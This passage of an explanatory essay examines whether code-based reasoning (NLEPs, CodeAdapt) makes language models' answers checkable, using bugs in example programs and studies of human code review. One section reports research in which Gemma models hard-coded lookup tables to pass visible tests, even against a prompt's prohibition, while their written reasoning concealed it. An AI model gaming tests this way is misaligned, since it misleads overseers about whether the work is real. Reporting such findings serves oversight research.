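An NLEP has to get everything right in one program, because the model never receives the output. Later methods let the model run some code and use the result to choose its next step. *Code-Enabled Language Models Can Outperform Reasoning Models on Diverse Tasks* (Zhang, Colas and colleagues, 2025) tests one such method, CodeAdapt. (This is Cedegao Zhang, not Tianhua Zhang of the NLEP paper.) In CodeAdapt, the model can alternate between prose and code for up to ten steps.

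Across eight tasks, four ordinary models averaged 66.5 with CodeAdapt and 46.6 without it. Four related reasoning models, which developers had trained to reason at length in words, averaged 61.9. On Countdown, a harder relative of the Game of 24 with ten numbers, the ordinary models using CodeAdapt scored 89.5% and the reasoning models 81.6%. The reasoning models did much better on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, scoring 71.8% against 48.8% for the ordinary models using CodeAdapt.

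With an interpreter but no examples, the models averaged only 48.3 and scored lower on Countdown than with ordinary chain of thought. CodeAdapt also gives each model two example solutions, chosen from its attempts at five practice problems for the task. This is task-specific prompting, which the NLEP method was meant to avoid, although the model produces the examples itself.

The models also did only part of their reasoning in code. Gemini 2.0 Flash did about 80% of its reasoning in code on logic puzzles, but only about 20% on AIME math problems and 10% on a creative word task. It rarely used code for reading comprehension. With NLEPs, the model writes a full program for all of these tasks, even when there is little to calculate.

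Developers now build code execution into their products. The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) places program of thoughts in an early period when researchers relied on prompts. Since then, developers have increasingly trained models to use tools, first by having them imitate examples and then by rewarding successful results. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar move from single programs to repeated cycles of writing, running and revising code. Its examples of current systems include Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

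According to OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* documentation, a model whose code fails can keep rewriting and running it until it works. Anthropic's service runs Claude's Python code and returns the results to Claude within the same request. Claude can also write programs that call other tools, for example to look up purchases and find the five customers who spent the most. To do this with an NLEP, the model would have to write the purchase data into the program.

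## What reading the program reveals

When a language model explains its answer in words, the explanation may not be what produced the answer. With an NLEP, the user reads the code that produced the answer. They can follow it line by line, correct a mistake and run the program again without calling the model. But they have to notice the mistake first, and they can see only what the model wrote in the program.

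*Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case for programs in general. In a Bongard problem, the solver must find the rule that separates two groups of six drawings. A model's stated rule might be that one group contains spirals and the other contains other shapes, when the model is really relying on some other feature. If the rule is a program that does the sorting, there is "a verifiable link between reasoning and outcome".

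That link exists only when a model can express the rule as code. Langenfeld and colleagues' system switched to chain of thought when none of its programs classified at least 90% of the example drawings correctly. When they gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the right rule, it classified 82.1% of new drawings correctly with programs, 83.5% with chain of thought and 86.5% with the combination.

### The interpreter's steps and the model's reasons

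In the first abstract of the NLEP paper, Zhang and colleagues describe the programs as "often interpretable" and say that a reader can check the intermediate steps afterwards. In the revised abstract, they call the programs interpretable because the programs outline "the exact reasoning process followed by the program interpreter". The revision drops "often", but it specifies that the reader sees the interpreter's process.

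An NLEP shows what the interpreter did with the facts and functions it received, but not why the model wrote those facts and functions rather than others. The reasons are somewhere in the calculations that produced the text. MIT's article therefore claims too much when it says that a user could check the program "to see exactly how the model reasoned".

Zhang and colleagues also argue that NLEPs are easier to interpret than program of thoughts because they keep knowledge separate from problem-solving. Their example is the bakery order, but the program-of-thoughts version of it is three multiplications and a sum, and is probably quicker to check than the NLEP. They report no test of whether readers understand NLEPs better than other formats or find more errors in them.

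### The presidents program

In one of the paper's main examples, GPT-4 writes a program to find which US presidents elected after 1950 were born on a Monday. The program prints Gerald Ford, Ronald Reagan and Bill Clinton. All three were born on a Monday, but Ford never won a presidential election. He became president when Richard Nixon resigned in August 1974, and lost to Jimmy Carter in 1976.

The fault is in the line that selects the presidents:

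```python
if birth_date.strftime("%A") == day_of_week and term_start.year > year:
```

The first half converts the birthday to a weekday and compares it with the one in the question. The second half checks whether the president's term began after 1950, which is true of Ford. To repair the program, a user could add a list of election wins to each president's entry:

```python
"Gerald Ford": {"birth_date": "1913-07-14", "term_start": "1974-08-09",
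                "elected": []},
"Ronald Reagan": {"birth_date": "1911-02-06", "term_start": "1981-01-20",
                  "elected": [1980, 1984]},
```

The selecting line would then check the elections:

```python
if birth_date.strftime("%A") == day_of_week and any(y > year for y in info["elected"]):
```

Ford's list is empty, so he fails the test, and the program prints only Reagan and Clinton. The user needs no further help from the model, but has to know some Python and look up the election years.

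Deleting Ford from the dictionary would be quicker and would also give the right answer to this question, but it would leave the faulty test in place. For a question about elections after 1960, that test would wrongly accept John F. Kennedy, who won in November 1960 and took office in January 1961.

The program also illustrates the reuse that MIT's article recommends. If the user changes `day_of_week` from "Monday" to "Wednesday", the program selects Jimmy Carter, the answer in the article. But it prints that the presidents "born on Mondays" are Jimmy Carter, because GPT-4 wrote the weekday into the sentence instead of inserting the variable. It did the same with the year 1950, so a user who changes either value must edit the sentence too.

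Even without the repair, the program correctly answers Carter for Wednesday, because Ford was not born on a Wednesday. A user who asked that question first would have seen no wrong answer to prompt a closer look at the code.

### A false answer without a crash

LangCode, Luo's toolkit for Python notebooks, comes with an example program for the Game of 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, it correctly prints `(((9 + 10) - 13) * 4)`. The program goes through every order of the numbers and every choice of operations. In simplified form, with `a`, `b`, `c` and `d` as the numbers, it builds each expression like this:

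```python
step1 = f"({a} {op1} {b})"
step2 = f"({step1} {op2} {c})"
step3 = f"({step2} {op3} {d})"
```

The first line combines two numbers. The second appends an operation and the third number to the result, and the last line does the same with the fourth. Every expression therefore has its brackets nested to the left. The program tries only this one of the five ways to bracket four numbers, so it covers 1,536 of the 7,680 possibilities.

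That is enough for many puzzles, but not for 3, 3, 8 and 8. The solution is 8 / (3 − 8/3), which equals 8 divided by one third, or 24. The result of 8/3 has to go to the right of the minus sign. The program finishes its search and prints that no correct expression exists. Since it doesn't crash, the retry procedure would not prompt the model for another program.

The program would still fail if the user added the missing brackets. Python rounds 8/3, so it calculates `8 / (3 - 8 / 3)` as 23.99999999999999, and the program accepts only a result exactly equal to 24. If the user also changed the program to allow for a tiny difference, it would still print the wrong expression, because it replaces each `/` with `//` before printing. In Python, `//` divides and rounds down, so the printed expression, `8 // (3 - 8 // 3)`, equals 8.

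Luo told MIT that an NLEP is like a digital calculator that always gives the correct result "as long as the program is correct". The Game of 24 program does not meet that condition. All three faults are visible in about 20 lines of code, but a user who fixed only the first would still get the same false message.

### How well people find errors

Zhang and colleagues published the presidents program with a caption saying it answers the question correctly, so the people who knew the method best apparently missed the mistake about Ford. The mistake is also typical. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (2026) examines bugs in Python code written by two recent models, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The failures often came from vague requirements or small departures from the intended meaning, which automatic checks alone could not resolve.

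The remedy proposed in that study is to describe the code in detailed plain language and ask the user specific questions about short parts of the description. For the presidents program, a useful question would be whether to include someone who took office without winning an election. Most people could answer that without reading Python.

NLEPs already contain some plain language in their comments, but a comment can hide a mistake as well as reveal it. The function in the presidents program finds presidents "elected after a certain year", according to the comment above it. A reader who trusted that comment would have no reason to check the test on `term_start`.

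Beginners may struggle to follow the code. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025), Zi, Li and colleagues asked 32 students from introductory programming courses to predict what short Python functions written by a model would return, with three inputs for each function. Some of the functions were incorrect. The students succeeded on only 32.5% of the tasks. Their difficulties included unfamiliar Python syntax and a tendency to assume that the model's code was right. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites earlier research in which experts also had trouble finding errors in such code.

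Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared words and code more directly in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. They asked 125 undergraduates to check solutions to school word problems and find the step with the error. Each student saw one of four formats: ordinary text, interactive text, interactive code or an interactive diagram. The interactive versions used coloured highlights and let students move through the steps.

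| Format | Judged the solution correctly | Found the faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% |

Students did significantly better with all three interactive formats than with ordinary text, but the differences in judging solutions among the three were not statistically significant. The benefit of the code format may therefore have come from its highlights and controls, which an NLEP in a plain notebook lacks. The figures for finding the faulty step are more informative than those for judging the solution, because nine of the ten solutions each student saw contained an error. A student who rejected every solution would have judged 90% of them correctly.

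The code in this experiment was also simple pseudocode for school arithmetic. The results are some evidence that people can check short, well-presented programs, but little evidence of whether they can check a complete NLEP with functions and library calls.

### Judgements that the code does not explain

Sometimes the code is correct and easy to follow, but the important decision happened before the interpreter ran. In the odd-one-out demonstration, for example, the stored data describes Twitter and Instagram in identical words, as social media platforms for sharing information and pictures, and Telegram as a service for messages and internet calls.

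The function returns the first service whose description appears only once, which is Telegram. It compares only the descriptions, so the result depends on GPT-4 having given Twitter and Instagram identical ones. If GPT-4 had described Twitter and Telegram as services for short text messages and Instagram as a service for photos, the same function would have returned Instagram. If all three descriptions had differed by even one word, the function would have returned Twitter, which is first in the list.

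A reader can see the descriptions and disagree with them, which is useful, but cannot tell why GPT-4 chose them. Here, one obvious possible reason is that Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the correct answer when they asked it to write the program.

Another LangCode example does even less computing. Asked for the first emperor of the Tang dynasty, the model wrote a program with these two working lines:

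```python
first_emperor_tang_dynasty = "Emperor Gaozu"
print(f"The first emperor of the Tang dynasty is {first_emperor_tang_dynasty}.")
```

The answer is correct, but the program reveals nothing that a reply in words would not. When the user asked for more about the emperor, the next program stored his birth, death, reign and other details in a dictionary and printed them in a paragraph. The dictionary makes it easier to check the facts one at a time, though it gives no source for any of them.

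The rule against storing the final answer in a variable would forbid the first of these programs. But a model could easily follow the rule without giving the reader any better evidence. For example, it could store a dictionary of dynasties and their first emperors, then look up "Tang", and the name would still come from the model's memory.

Users can read and edit the rules in a decision tree for classifying text. GPT-4's tree for judging grammar, for example, labels a sentence unacceptable if an entailment classifier answers no to "The sentence is punctuated correctly." A user who thinks a missing comma should not count as bad grammar can see this rule and remove it. But if the classifier misjudges the punctuation, the user cannot learn why from reading the tree.

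### When code reveals more than an explanation

In some cases, the code is still a better guide than the model's own account. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, trained two of Google's Gemma 3 models to repair faulty programs. The prompt displayed several tests, and the models received a reward for passing them. Both models learned to write lookup tables that matched each displayed input to its expected output, without solving the problem. The smaller model eventually passed nearly all the displayed tests but only about 32% of a hidden set.

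After standard training, the models' written reasoning almost never mentioned the lookup tables. In one example, the prompt explicitly prohibited them. The reasoning covered empty lists and other unusual inputs, but the final code returned a stored answer for each displayed test. Someone reading only the reasoning would have thought the model was trying to fix the program, but the shortcut was obvious in the code.

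Jia and colleagues also tried four changes to the training method. Three made the models mention the lookup tables much more often, but the models still used the tables.

The result supports reading a program instead of relying on the model's description of it, which in an NLEP includes the comments. It does not show how often NLEPs contain such shortcuts, because the training rewarded the models for passing tests they could see. The code also did not reveal why the models wrote lookup tables, which the researchers could explain because they had designed the reward.

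### Privacy

MIT's article says that NLEPs could improve privacy because the programs run locally, so users need not send sensitive data to a company such as OpenAI or Google, but local execution alone does not ensure this. If GPT-4 writes the program, OpenAI receives the question and any data in it, even if the program runs on the user's computer. For example, someone who pastes in a list of patients and asks which are overdue for a test has sent the patients' names to OpenAI.

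LangCode can also send data that the user did not type into the question. Its preview function copies the first few rows of a file into a notebook cell as comments. By default, LangCode includes all earlier cells when it requests a new program, so the next request contains those rows. Requests go through a server that LangCode's developers provide, unless the user sets up another one. The generated program may also contact websites when it runs. LangCode has a setting meant to avoid generating such code, but it may not always work.

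A more private approach is to give the model the column names but no rows, and ask for a program that reads the file. The user can then check the program for web requests before running it on the real data. The company would still see the question and the column names, but not the patients' records.
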